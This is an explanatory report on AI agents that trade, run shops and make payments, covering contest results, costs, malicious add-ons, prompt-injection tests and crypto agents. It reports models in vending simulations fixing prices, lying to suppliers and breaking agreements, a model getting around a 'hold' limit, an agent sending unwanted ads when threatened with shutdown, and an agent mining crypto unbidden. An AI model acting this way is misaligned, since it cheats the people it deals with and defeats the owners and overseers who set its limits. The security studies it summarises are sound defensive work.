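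People with little time face a similar problem. A nurse on a 12-hour shift may not see her agent's question until the evening, when the cheap flight it found is gone. People like her need an agent that can act within a budget they have already approved.

Nadia's agent shouldn't necessarily take more risk in general, because mistakes may also be harder on her when getting a refund involves long forms and phone calls. The rule for when to ask weighs the burden of an interruption against the loss from an error, and both are greater for her, so the threshold might hardly change. She would gain more from letting the agent pay familiar companies from a capped account and approving other payments by voice. Without the agent, she might have to give a carer her bank card and PIN, which could put far more of her money at risk.

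## How agents perform when they trade or run a business

An agent that trades without asking can lose its owner's money, so the owner needs some reason to expect gains. When an analyst asked about agents' returns in July 2026, Robinhood's chief executive gave no figures. The public evidence comes from contests between models, replays of past markets, and about 3,500 agents that traded their owners' real money.

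### Alpha Arena

In October 2025 the start-up Nof1 ran a contest called Alpha Arena, in which six language models each traded cryptocurrency with $10,000 of real money on the exchange Hyperliquid, without anyone approving the trades. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* explains the rules. Every two or three minutes, a program sent each model recent prices, trading volumes and the state of its account, but no news. The model could bet on any of six coins rising or falling, keep its existing positions or close them. Its only goal was to maximise profit.

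The models traded perpetual futures, contracts that follow a coin's price and allow a bet several times larger than the account. On 19 October, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had $10,259 and bought bitcoin futures worth about $67,000. It planned to sell if bitcoin rose to $111,000 or fell to $106,361. It kept to this plan through 443 checks over almost 16 hours, until bitcoin reached $111,000 and the trade made about $1,800. If bitcoin had fallen by 1.5% instead, Claude would have lost about $1,000, a tenth of the account.

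GPT-5 lost 63% of its money in just over two weeks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude also lost money, according to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*. Only two models, DeepSeek v3.1 and Qwen3-Max, made a profit, and *Zero alpha* (Ross, 2025) describes their gains as small compared with the swings in the accounts' value.

Fees were a large part of the problem in Nof1's trial runs. The models kept taking profits smaller than the cost of the trade, so Nof1 told them to make fewer, larger bets and to write an exit plan for each one.

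Small changes to the prompt also had large effects. An early version listed prices from newest to oldest, with the order explained, but several models still read them as oldest to newest and got the market's direction wrong. When the prompt used both "free collateral" and "available cash" for the same sum, models sometimes hesitated to act. An owner who writes her own trading instructions could make a similar mistake and might notice only some odd trades.

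Qwen's stated confidence was usually the highest and GPT-5's the lowest, but Nof1 found no apparent link between the models' confidence and their results. An owner therefore shouldn't let an agent bet more just because its stated confidence is high.

Nof1 next ran four contests in US technology shares, giving each of eight models $10,000 per contest. Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* reported that only 6 of the 32 results were profitable and that the models lost about a third of the money, roughly $107,000. Under one prompt, Grok 4.20 traded 158 times and Qwen 1,418 times. Grok made money in all four contests, with an average gain of 12%, according to a post by Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, that ForkLog (2025) reproduced. The other seven models therefore had two profitable results out of 28.

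### Skill or luck?

On 27 October, a week before the first contest ended, DeepSeek and Qwen had both more than doubled their money, but most of the gains disappeared within a week. Ross simulated traders who bet at random on the same coins, about as often and with similar borrowing, and about 10% of them did as well as the best model had by 27 October. Among six independent random traders, the chance that at least one does that well is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. The models weren't independent, because they all traded the same six coins, but the leader of a small contest will often look skilled even if nobody is.

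Grok 4.20's profits in all four contests may be weaker evidence of skill than they seem. If each result had an independent 6 in 32 chance of being profitable, there would be only about a 1% chance that any of the eight models would profit in all four. But the contests covered the same two weeks and the same kind of shares, so one lucky preference could have paid off in all of them.

Even a year is too short to detect modest skill. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026), the typical margin of error (one standard error) on an agent's skill was 7.2 percentage points after about a year. At that rate, an agent that truly beat the market by 3 points a year would need about 23 years to show it by the usual statistical standard. Repeating the test in different markets helps, because an agent that always bets on rising prices will look skilled whenever prices rise.

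Contests could also miss the best agents. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, wrote on his blog that once AI trading strategies start working, "you will not hear about it for a while". This is plausible because traders have good reason to keep profitable methods secret. But a hedge fund's secret success doesn't help an owner whose agent uses a public model and public data.

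### Longer tests of newer models

*LiveMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models from 13 April to 13 May 2026. The models traded at live prices with pretend money (paper trading). Each started with $10,000 and could buy six cryptocurrencies and 17 US shares. Of the 23 valid results, 21 were profitable, with returns from −2.07% to +7.79%. Buying and holding the assets would also have made money, so the profits aren't evidence of skill.

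Grok 4.20 had both the worst and the best results, losing 2.07% with a basic set of tools and gaining 7.79% with a larger one. A customer who chose Grok because it won Nof1's contest could have had either result, depending on which tools her broker offered.

A model's returns also didn't show how often it broke the rules. In one version of the test, the models had to obey strict limits, such as a maximum share of the account in any one asset. Their returns ranged from 3.1% to 5.8%, and their largest falls from a peak were between 4.3% and 5.7%, but they kept all the strict limits in only 61% to 89% of decision rounds. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 earned almost the same return, though GPT-5.4 complied in 68% of rounds and DeepSeek in 88%. Many violations happened because a model miscalculated how much it would own after a trade. A broker's software can do this calculation reliably, so the broker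 should enforce such limits itself.

Wang's test is the most useful for comparing agents with an index. It is a backtest, which replays past prices to see how a strategy would have done. The agents chose among 56 large US shares once every five trading days. Wang tested six models over three periods, in 91 runs, and compared the results with SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies.

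| Period | SPY's return | SPY's largest fall | Average return of each model | A simple trend-following rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to November 2026 | +12.1% | 8.9% | −0.6% to +8.1% | +19.0% |
| 2022, a falling market | −18.6% | 24.5% | −8.4% to +1.4% | −5.9% |
| 2020, a crash and recovery | +17.2% | 33.7% | +0.9% to +25.4% | +67.4% |

The models did better than SPY in 2022 mainly because they kept more than half their money in cash. Holding cash lowered their returns in 2026. They also mistimed the 2020 crash: on average, they had 69% of their money in shares at the February peak, 14% at the March bottom, and only 42% at the end of June, after much of the recovery.

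Investors measure how well someone picks shares using alpha, the part of a return that remains after subtracting what the market and broad types of share have earned. None of the 91 runs had an alpha clearly different from zero, and the average was −2.3% a year. When Wang replaced each share the agents traded with a random one from the same industry, the agents' choices did hardly any better than the random ones.

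A backtest usually overstates a language model's skill, because the model may have read about what happened next. Without seeing any data, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly named the direction of 75% of share price moves in 2022. Always guessing the more common direction would have been right 53% of the time. Wang hid company names and dates in half of the main tests to reduce this advantage. The models showed no skill at picking shares, whether or not the names and dates were hidden.

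Backtests can also give an agent news before it was public. A simple rule that traded on company announcements appeared to earn 0.32% per trade when the test matched news to prices by date. When the rule could act only after each announcement was public, it lost 0.07% per trade. Someone selling a trading agent could make this mistake unknowingly and advertise profits that no customer could have earned.

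A high return can also come without any skill at picking shares. Klement's *AI cannot pick stocks* describes a Tsinghua University test in which Qwen 3.6 Plus gained 85.3% on Chinese shares, while the index gained 36.9%. Qwen's alpha was still negative, because its profit came from owning types of share that happened to do well. Of the ten models, only Claude Opus 4.7 had a positive alpha, at just 0.2%.

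The best counterexample is a paper-trading account that gained 34.5% between March and August 2026, while SPY gained 14.4%. Jia, Yu and colleagues (*Inside the Trading Loop*, 2026) designed it to combine language models with fixed rules for buying shares that have been rising. But the account ran on fixed fallback rules during the live test, so its gain is weak evidence about the language models' judgement. It also had a larger fall than SPY during the period.

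These studies mostly leave out the strongest current models, and Wang's used small and mid-sized ones. More capable models might do better, but so far general ability hasn't reliably carried over to trading. *AI-Trader* (2025), an earlier live test in several markets, found that most of its agents had poor returns and weak risk control.

### Agents that traded their owners' money

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest test with real customers. Over 21 days in February and March 2026, agents traded 12 memecoins (cryptocurrencies that people buy mostly as jokes or gambles) in 3,505 accounts funded by customers. Every agent used the same Qwen model. 16.2% of the accounts made a profit, and the median account lost about half its money.

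The game was unusually harsh because its organisers removed the weakest coin from time to time and charged 2.3% on every trade. At that rate, an agent that put its whole balance into each trade would lose half of it after 30 trades, even if prices never moved. The results are a poor guide to trading large US shares, but they show how quickly an active agent can lose its owner's money when fees are high.

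Users of a later platform from the same laboratory created a second group of agents, which traded mostly with pretend money. Over one week in August 2026, 15% of the agents made a profit, compared with 53% of a sample of human traders on the same exchange. The human sample came from a leaderboard, which may have favoured successful traders. But the laboratory built the platform, so it had little reason to exaggerate the agents' failures.

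One of the agents' main mistakes was borrowing as much in volatile markets as in calm ones. Their median bet was five times the money behind it in both. The laboratory tried to make them more careful by having them state how far the price could fall before the exchange closed the position. Agents that stated this figure bet just as much, and lost their whole stake more often than agents that didn't (5.8% compared with 1.2%). Agents may have been more likely to state it when they were already planning an aggressive bet. An automatic order to sell after a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved the average result by 0.39% per position, but not enough to make the agents profitable.

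### What a $2,000 account has to earn

Suppose Ruth puts $2,000 into an account where an agent makes 20 trades a month of $400 each. Wang's backtest charges each trade 0.05%, or half of a 0.1% gap between buying and selling prices, and then adds a tenth of the overnight price change. If that change averages 0.5%, each trade costs 0.1%, or 40 cents. Ruth pays $8 a month, or $96 a year, even with no commission.

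Whoever runs a trading agent also has to pay for the model. Barton and colleagues replayed 416 past market situations with three models and found no measurable difference in the quality of their decisions. But the decisions cost $8.25 with Qwen3.7-plus (about 2 cents each) and $203.61 with Claude Fable 5 (about 49 cents each).

| Model and number of decisions | Trading costs a year | Model fees a year | Return needed to break even |
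|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-plus, once a trading day | $96 | $5 | 5% |
| Qwen3.7-plus, seven times a trading day | $96 | $35 | 6.5% |
| Claude Fable 5, once a trading day | $96 | $123 | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5, seven times a trading day | $96 | $863 | 48% |

These returns would only get Ruth back to $2,000. If she could have earned 9% from an index fund, an agent using Fable once a day would need to earn about 20% before costs to match it. None of the models in Wang's test averaged more than 8.1% in 2026.

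Model fees matter less in a larger account. With $20,000, the daily Fable fees would fall from about 6% of the account to 0.6%. Trading costs wouldn't shrink as a share of the account, because the trades would probably grow with it. The choice of market matters even more. At the memecoin game's 2.3% fee, the same 20 trades would cost Ruth $184 a month, which would use up her $2,000 in less than a year unless the coins rose.

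### Do ordinary investors gain from professional tools?

In *Put institutional power to work*, Robinhood argues that agents give ordinary people tools that used to belong to professionals. Better Markets, a US non-profit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, replies that small investors don't gain from frequent trading.

Agents can do some of the work of a professional's staff, particularly research and following rules. When Wang told a GPT-based agent to keep 30% in cash during uncertain markets, it held less in shares in all six comparisons, and the largest fall in its portfolio's value shrank by 9.4 percentage points on average. The investment firm Intelligent Alpha found that ChatGPT correctly predicted the direction of companies' earnings estimates 68% of the time in the last quarter of 2025, Business Standard reported. But correct predictions don't necessarily make money,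 since share prices may already reflect them.

The evidence on frequent trading favours Better Markets' view. In the second group of agents that Barton and colleagues studied, positions held for more than a day had a median gain of 0.23%, while those held for less than an hour had a median loss of 0.15%. Part of the difference may arise because agents close losing positions early, but Nof1 also found that agents trade too much.

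Professionals also have advantages that an agent can't give Ruth, such as private research and cheaper trades. Jim Moran, whose blog *Flat Circle* compared 11 trading contests, thinks the same agents would do better inside a top hedge fund. At least one model made money in every contest he tracked, but the median model was profitable in only two. Azhang said that giving a model money and leaving it alone is "not a thing yet", even though he has a business interest in trading agents through Nof1, which is building a system for ordinary investors to create their own.

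An agent could still be useful to Ruth if it traded rarely. It could put $100 a month into an index fund, which would cost about $1.20 a year at the same 0.1% rate, and tell her when her investments had drifted from her plan. It wouldn't need to predict share prices, and a cheap model would do. But an ordinary automatic payment can buy the fund too, so the agent would add only the monitoring.

### Running a shop

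Running a business tests different abilities from trading. A shopkeeper has to order stock, set prices and deal with customers who want discounts, but doesn't need to outguess thousands of other traders. In Project Vend, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's office, selling real products to real customers.

Claude could find suppliers, answer customers, set prices and manage stock, but the shop it ran lost money in the first phase. Its mistakes added up, and customers talked it into discounts, according to IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026). The second phase went better, but Anthropic and Andon Labs had by then introduced a newer model, revised instructions, extra tools and new roles all at once, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the model.

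Andon Labs has since put agents in charge of other physical shops. One agent, Mona, made 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales and closed business deals, but lost money on a publicity event it ran, according to the news aggregator Distill Intelligence. The sales figure doesn't account for costs, so this shows that an agent can keep a shop running but not that it can make a profit.

Simulations make it easier to compare models. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. The agent negotiates with suppliers, some of them dishonest, and deals with late deliveries and daily fees. The score is the average of five runs, so one lucky year affects it less.

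### Lying and price-fixing for profit

In July 2026 Andon Labs published results from a simulation in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines on a busy San Francisco street. The models could email one another under false names. They soon began to coordinate prices, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and then sold below it.

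In a Vending-Bench test, Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. It also broke 11 agreements, far more than its rivals, and lied to suppliers, according to Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026). It signed price-fixing deals while secretly cutting its own prices. In another test, Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in most runs but still earned less than expected, according to Distill Intelligence.

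No real customer overpaid in these simulations, and the models may have treated them as a game. But an agent that behaved the same way in a real shop could cheat suppliers and break competition law. A score that counts only money gives an agent no reason to keep a promise that reduces its sales. Hannah Fry's agent sent unwanted advertisements when her team threatened to switch it off, which suggests that pressure to sell can also cause trouble outside a simulation.

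Agents can also obey the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose. In a trial for Alpha Arena, Nof1 barred Gemini 2.5 Flash from choosing "hold" more than three times in a row. The model's reasoning included complaints about the limit, and it used another permitted action to break the sequence before going back to holding. An owner who tells a shop agent not to agree on prices with competitors should therefore also block it from emailing them.

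### When many agents buy the same thing

Agents that never contact each other can still act together if they use similar models and see the same information. This herding can hurt the agents that trade last. Suppose a simple automated exchange holds $100,000 and 100,000 tokens, and sets its price so that the product of the two amounts stays constant. If 100 agents each spend $500 on tokens, the price of a token rises from $1 to $2.25.

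The first agent pays about $1 per token and the last about $2.24. If the first agent sells at the peak, it turns $500 into $1,111. If everyone else then sells before the last agent, the last agent gets back only about $223. All 100 agents follow the same idea, but their results depend on the order in which they act.

The best observational evidence that agents trade alike comes from the memecoin game. On 1 March 2026, 1,544 of its 3,454 active accounts bought the same token, FEET, within one hour. Barton and colleagues also counted 3,878 times when at least ten accounts sold together within ten minutes. The agents' holdings became more alike during the game. The agents traded real money, but the game had no comparison group of humans or of agents running different models, and people also rush into memecoins together.

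The way a platform displays information can encourage herding. In the laboratory's second group, the agents saw a short list that included the three coins with the largest gains. They bought the third-ranked coin about 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which wasn't on the list, although the two had performed almost equally well. Thousands of agents reading the same list could all buy the same three coins.

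Using different models may not stop agents from crowding into the same shares. In Wang's simulated trading, the five models that traded regularly came from three companies, yet all tended to buy the shares with the most positive news. They would have gained little from this, because good news had almost no relationship with the next week's returns.

Herding differs from collusion. In tacit collusion, competitors all benefit by keeping prices favourable to themselves without making an agreement. The agents that bought FEET mostly hurt one another. When the laboratory checked, 89% of the launch-day buyers who still held it had lost money. The vending machine models colluded openly by email, but only in a simulation. Neither case shows that trading agents have tacitly colluded in a real market.

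Agents are also still too few to move the prices of the largest companies' shares much. If 45% of Robinhood's roughly 200,000 agent accounts, about the same proportion as bought FEET, each spent $500 on one company, they would spend about $45 million. That would hardly affect Apple's share price, but it could sharply raise the price of a small company whose shares normally trade for a few million dollars a day. Ruth could avoid paying the highest price by giving her agent a limit order, which sets the most it may pay per share, but this wouldn't protect her if the other agents all sold the next day.

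## Misuse by outsiders, by owners and by agents no one can stop

Agents can lose money by accident, through a bad trade or a misread request, but people can also misuse them on purpose. A thief can turn an agent against its owner, and an owner can use one to cheat strangers. An agent with its own cryptocurrency might also keep doing harm if nobody can freeze its money or switch it off. The limits an owner sets work best against thieves, because she wants those limits to hold, whereas a dishonest owner can remove them.

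| Misuse | Who usually loses | Limits that help most |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider hijacks the agent or steals its logins | The owner | A small balance, a fixed list of recipients, few stored passwords |
| The owner uses the agent for fraud or market manipulation | Strangers | Identity checks and monitoring by banks, brokers and AI companies |
| The agent keeps acting with its own crypto | Strangers, and sometimes the owner | Spending limits and an off-switch, built in before the agent starts |

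### Malicious add-ons and exposed computers

OpenClaw's owners can download add-ons, or skills, from a marketplace called ClawHub. In early February 2026 the security company Koi Security found that 341 of the 2,857 skills it audited there, about 12%, were malicious, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Find 341 Malicious ClawHub Skills Stealing Data from OpenClaw Users* (2026). The researcher Paul McCarty counted 386 that posed as crypto trading tools and stole wallet keys, exchange credentials and saved passwords. Infosecurity Magazine's *Hundreds of Malicious Crypto Trading Add-Ons Found in Moltbot/OpenClaw* reported that one publisher's malicious skills had almost 7,000 downloads. By 5 February investigators had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026).

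Broader counts give much lower rates. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380, or 0.16%, and *MalSkills* (2026) confirmed 400 in a collection of about 150,000. Koi audited a single marketplace during a criminal campaign, which probably explains much of the difference. But the low average probably understates the risk for someone who wants an agent to trade crypto, because she would be searching for the kind of add-on that the thieves imitated.

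She can't rely on the marketplaces to find every malicious skill either. *MalSkills* found 262 previously unreported ones in three marketplaces that say they have security checks. In August, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported that one family of malicious skills had reached 1.7 million downloads. The number of victims could be far lower, since one person can download a skill several times and attackers can inflate the count.

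Some owners also leave the agent itself open to strangers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that the security company SecurityScorecard found 40,214 OpenClaw installations exposed to the public internet. The company said attackers could take over the host computer in 12,812 of these cases. It also linked 549 of the installations to earlier breaches, but that doesn't establish that OpenClaw caused them.

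SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* argues that the immediate risk is access, not autonomy. This is right about stolen credentials. If Ruth's agent asks before every payment but keeps her bank password on its disk, a thief who copies the password can use it without the agent, so the approval prompts won't stop him. Hudson Rock, another security company, has documented a case in which malware copied a victim's OpenClaw configuration.

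In September 2026 Anthropic told some customers that malware on their own computers had copied their active Claude logins. The thieves used up the victims' allowances and made unauthorised charges. Anthropic signed the victims out, removed their saved cards and refunded the charges it could trace to the thefts, according to Engadget's *Anthropic automatically signs out Claude users to protect them from hackers*. The malware collects whatever passwords and logins it finds, not just Claude logins, so an owner can reduce her losses by storing fewer of them on her computer and giving the agent a card with a low limit.

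### The disputed gift purchases

Jason Weitzman, a former information security director in Martinez, California, found charges in euros for gifts he said he had never bought. Two charges, totalling about $315, went through, and more followed over the next two days. He blamed a Claude add-on, which he said had instructed Claude to buy gift accounts using payment details stored on his computer. Anthropic said the charges appeared to come from a compromise of his device, not from the Claude app (ABC7 San Francisco, *Martinez man says his AI was hacked*, 2026).

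These explanations overlap, because a malicious add-on is one way to compromise a device. They don't establish whether Claude made the purchases or a thief made them with a stolen login. Other Claude users had already reported gift subscriptions they never bought, which PYMNTS's *Gift Card Loophole Gives Hackers a New Way to Cash Out* attributed to account takeovers. That makes a stolen login plausible in Weitzman's case but doesn't rule out the add-on. Chase, his bank, said he declined to provide evidence of hacking, but he said Chase never asked for any. ABC7 San Francisco mentions no independent examination of his computer.

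A list of approved recipients might not have helped, because Weitzman already paid Anthropic for a subscription. A monthly card limit just above the subscription price would have blocked most of the loss, whoever made the purchases. He got his money back after the television station contacted Anthropic.

### How often does hostile text work?

The security company Gray Swan AI ran a public prompt injection contest sponsored by the UK's AI Security Institute and several AI companies. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Some attempts succeeded against every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models weren't reliably more resistant.

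In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's final answer also hid what had happened. An owner who reads only her agent's summary could therefore miss a successful attack. But the contestants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Real attackers usually know less, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound for this type of attack, not as an estimate of how often it happens.

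Repeated attempts can succeed even when each one is unlikely to work. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of working, 100 attempts would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once.

These models are now old, and a July 2026 test of newer ones found a large difference between companies. Anthropic commissioned the test from Trajectory Labs, which ran each of 72 scenarios ten times against coding agents. Outside the test, a successful attack could have caused financial fraud or the theft of private data. No attack worked against Claude Code in auto mode, a setting in which an automated reviewer, rather than the user, checks the agent's actions.

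| Model and setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0 of 720 for each model |
| The same Claude models without added safeguards | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's automated review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, full access | 19.03% |

Anthropic published these figures to support its own product, though Trajectory Labs kept the scenarios hidden from Anthropic. Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against an older Claude model and didn't adapt them to the models in the test, whereas a determined thief would. Trajectory Labs also used its own browser connection, so it didn't test the safeguards in either company's browser product, and OpenAI has since updated its automated review. Because the 720 attempts repeated only 72 scenarios, attacks could still succeed in about 4% of similar scenarios even after a perfect record in the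 test.

Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who has long written about prompt injection, said he wanted more independent confirmation and preferred to deny agents access to anything that could do harm. Later in August, Willison described a researcher's report of an attack on auto mode that worked about 80% of the time, but he agreed with a reader that it wasn't prompt injection in the usual sense.

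None of these tests measured household payments. The closest, Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, tested an agent with 26 different models on a real scam website that demanded $3 for a worthless software licence. The agent paid when running four of them. Zscaler, which sells security products, used pretend money and set no spending limit. A $500 cap wouldn't have stopped a $3 payment, but a list of approved recipients would have.

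### Checks that don't depend on the model

A program outside the model can enforce a list of approved recipients. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) replayed 4,371 attacks from a public contest with a $6,500 prize pool against 14 models in a simulated bank. In the settings with such a list, the models acting alone sent money to someone not on it in 140 of 76,842 runs. When a separate program checked each payment first, this happened in none of 69,297 runs. Payments still went through in 25,370 of those runs, so the program wasn't simply blocking every payment.

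Uchibeke's company develops this kind of check, but the result is easy to believe. A program that compares a recipient with a list will give the same answer however persuasive the attacker's story is. The test included no ordinary customers, so it didn't measure how often such a check would block a payment the owner wanted.

A list also doesn't block improper payments to approved recipients. In one setting that allowed documented payments to a single recipient, the attackers' messages led the models to request a payment in 79% of runs, nearly always to that recipient. Some of these requests may have been reasonable under the rules. But if a prankster persuaded Ruth's agent to pay her electricity company five times, the list would allow all five payments, so she would also need a monthly limit for each recipient.

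Signed permission doesn't stop an attacker from steering an agent towards a bad purchase either. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) tested a shopping agent that used Google's Agent Payments Protocol and ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model. Hostile text changed the agent's ranking of products in every attempt, without breaking any signature.

### Two early crypto cases

In 2024 the creators of an agent called Freysa gave it about $50,000 in crypto and told it never to transfer the money. Anyone could pay a fee to try to change its mind. After 482 attempts one player succeeded and won about $47,000, according to PYMNTS's *Social Engineering Game Exposes AI’s Achilles’ Heel, Experts Say*. Freysa illustrates why an instruction is weaker than a limit, but it is a poor guide to how current models behave. Its creators also wanted people to attack it, and the players knew they were paying to enter a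 game.

The following year an agent called aixbt lost about 55 ether, worth roughly $100,000. Its account on X said it "got baited" into sending the money. Its team denied this and said an intruder had gained access to a dashboard and used it to take the funds, according to Protos' *‘AI’ crypto trading agent, aixbt, hacked for $100K*. The agent then changed its story and promised better security after a move to new servers.

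*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes aixbt as the victim of an attack on the agent itself, but aixbt's team disputes this. The team had an interest in defending its agent, but its explanation is more specific than the agent's, and an agent's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence. If the team is right that an intruder got into the dashboard, a model that was harder to trick wouldn't have saved the money. A limit on each transfer could have, as long as the intruder couldn't change it from the dashboard.

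### Owners who use agents to cheat others

There is much less evidence of owners using payment agents to commit crimes. Marino and Juels open with three real incidents: the aixbt theft, Lobstar Wilde's accidental transfer, and an agent at Alibaba that began mining cryptocurrency without being told to. In none of these did an owner set out to defraud anyone. Mao and colleagues include market manipulation and breaches of financial rules in their survey, but they call some of its twelve routes to harm more speculative because few works demonstrate them directly. The vending machine agents that fixed prices were in a simulation.

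Criminals already launder money through cryptocurrency, so it is reasonable to expect some of them to use agents, mainly to cut costs. Suppose a fraud earns $50 from one person in every 1,000 the fraudster contacts. If each contact takes him five minutes, he works 83 hours for $50. If an agent makes each contact for 2 cents, he spends $20 and keeps $30. Cheap agents could therefore make small frauds like this worthwhile. Marino and Juels also cite research suggesting that even well-meaning people are more inclined to act unethically when an agent acts for them.

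A spending cap does little to prevent this, because the fraudster wants to receive money. Other companies control the useful limits. A bank can freeze the account that receives the money, a broker can close the account of a customer whose agent manipulates share prices, and an AI company can cut off access to its model. Identity checks help by making it harder for a fraudster to open a new account under another name.

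These companies will also block innocent people. Suppose one in 10,000 owners is a fraudster, and a monitoring system catches 90% of fraudsters but wrongly flags 1% of honest owners. Among a million owners, it would flag 90 fraudsters and 9,999 honest people. Anthropic banned the Claude account of Weitzman, who says he was the victim, but later restored it. A temporary hold with a quick way to appeal would be a better first response than a ban, unless the evidence of fraud is already strong.

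### The argument that nobody could stop some agents

Marino and Juels argue from five premises that agents with access to crypto can cause harm that agents using ordinary money can't. Much of their argument concerns smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that can hold crypto and pay it out automatically.

1. No bank or government controls a blockchain, so usually nobody can freeze an account or halt a transfer.
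2. Usually nobody can reverse a completed transfer, or change a smart contract once it is running.
3. Crypto accounts don't carry their owners' names, so investigators may be unable to tell whose agent made a payment, or whether an agent made it at all.
4. A smart contract can guarantee payment, so strangers may work for an agent without trusting it or knowing what it is.
5. Agents make mistakes, pursue goals nobody intended and can serve criminals, and they can do all this faster and on a larger scale than people.

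If these premises are true, a harmful agent could be hard to find and stop, and it could hire help. In the paper's hypothetical example, an owner tells an agent to increase its crypto holdings however it likes, and the agent sets up a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. Even if the owner switches the agent off, the contract can keep taking money from new victims.

The second premise is the strongest, since neither Pash nor anyone else could recall Lobstar Wilde's tokens. Marino and Juels acknowledge exceptions to it. Ethereum's users have reversed transactions at least once, and some contracts include a way to shut them down. The fifth premise is also well supported, at least for mistakes. The fourth is the most speculative, because the paper gives no real case of an agent recruiting people for a crime in this way.

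### Who can still cut an agent off?

The first premise is weaker than it sounds. Most sellers want ordinary money, so an agent usually needs an exchange to convert its crypto, and the exchange can check identities and refuse. Companies that issue stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to keep a steady value, can freeze them. The public record of transfers can help investigators trace payments. Marino and Juels accept that these controls would make the harms milder, but note that some exchanges enforce their rules poorly.

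An agent also needs a computer and a model. If it uses a commercial model, the provider can close its account. Lobstar Wilde did nothing for more than six hours when its provider rejected its requests. A hosting company can also switch off the computer. This dependence on other companies is the best reply to the claim that nobody could stop an agent, and it probably applies to most agents today.

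Companies that supply an agent's model or computers can't always stop it. An agent that runs a freely downloadable model doesn't need a model provider, and some developers now run agents on decentralised networks, where no single company can switch them off. Stopping an agent also doesn't stop a smart contract it has already released. And a company can act only if it notices the problem, but a business that rents out computers may not know that its customer is an agent.

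Critics might also say that these crypto crimes are familiar, and people do already run frauds through smart contracts that nobody can remove. Marino and Juels therefore go too far in calling the harms categorically new, though they also argue that agents add scale, errors and goals of their own. The threat of arrest deters some human fraudsters, but it may not deter an agent, and the person who launched the agent might be impossible to find.

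A complete ban would also block lawful uses. Mao and colleagues describe systems that let an agent pay small sums for data or computing time as it uses them, without opening an account with each supplier. Other systems protect an honest buyer by holding the money, under a contract that neither side can alter, until the seller delivers. The developers of one standard for such deals said agents had exchanged more than $3 million on one platform without this protection, though nobody has audited the figure.

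Instead of a ban, Marino and Juels call for research into testing agents before release, limiting their funds, requiring a person's signature on some payments, and building off-switches into the contracts agents create. A thief who steals an off-switch could shut down an honest contract, but requiring several people to approve its use would reduce that risk. Most of these limits have to be in place before the agent starts, because it may be too late to add them once the agent has caused harm.

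### Why the owner's risk tolerance can't settle this

Suppose Ruth puts $500 into a crypto wallet and lets an agent trade with it, expecting to gain $100 a year. Suppose also that each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the agent starts a scheme that costs strangers $200,000. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real chance.

If the scheme also costs Ruth her $500, her average loss from it is 50 cents a year. That is a good deal for her even if she is fairly cautious. But the strangers lose an average of $200 a year, twice what she gains. Her $500 cap protects only her, and measuring her risk tolerance more accurately wouldn't change this.

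The rule for when an agent should ask has the same weakness if L, the loss from a mistake, includes only the owner's money. Adding other people's losses would improve the calculation, but Ruth still wouldn't have their consent. Unlike Freysa's players, who chose to pay for a game they might lose, the victims of a pyramid scheme never agreed to take part in Ruth's experiment.

Ruth can therefore decide for herself how much to put in the wallet, but she shouldn't be the only one to decide whether the agent has an off-switch or whether it may release contracts that nobody can change. Her promise to repay the victims wouldn't be enough, because she has about $85,000 in savings and they would have lost $200,000.

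## Who pays when an agent makes a mistake

When an agent spends money its owner didn't want to spend, who bears the loss depends mostly on how the agent paid. US law has different rules for bank transfers, credit cards and shares, and lawmakers wrote nearly all of them before agents existed. Companies' contracts fill many of the gaps, usually in the company's favour.

### One $3,000 mistake, four outcomes

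Suppose Ruth tells her agent to spend up to $300, and it misreads the number and spends $3,000. No thief is involved.

| How the agent paid | Who probably bears the loss | What Ruth can do |
|---|---|---|
| Bank transfer, using her password | Ruth | Ask the recipient to return the money |
| Credit card | The shop if she wins a dispute, otherwise Ruth | Return the goods or dispute the charge |
| Purchase of shares | Ruth, but only any fall in their price | Sell the shares |
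| Crypto transfer | Ruth | Ask the recipient to send it back |

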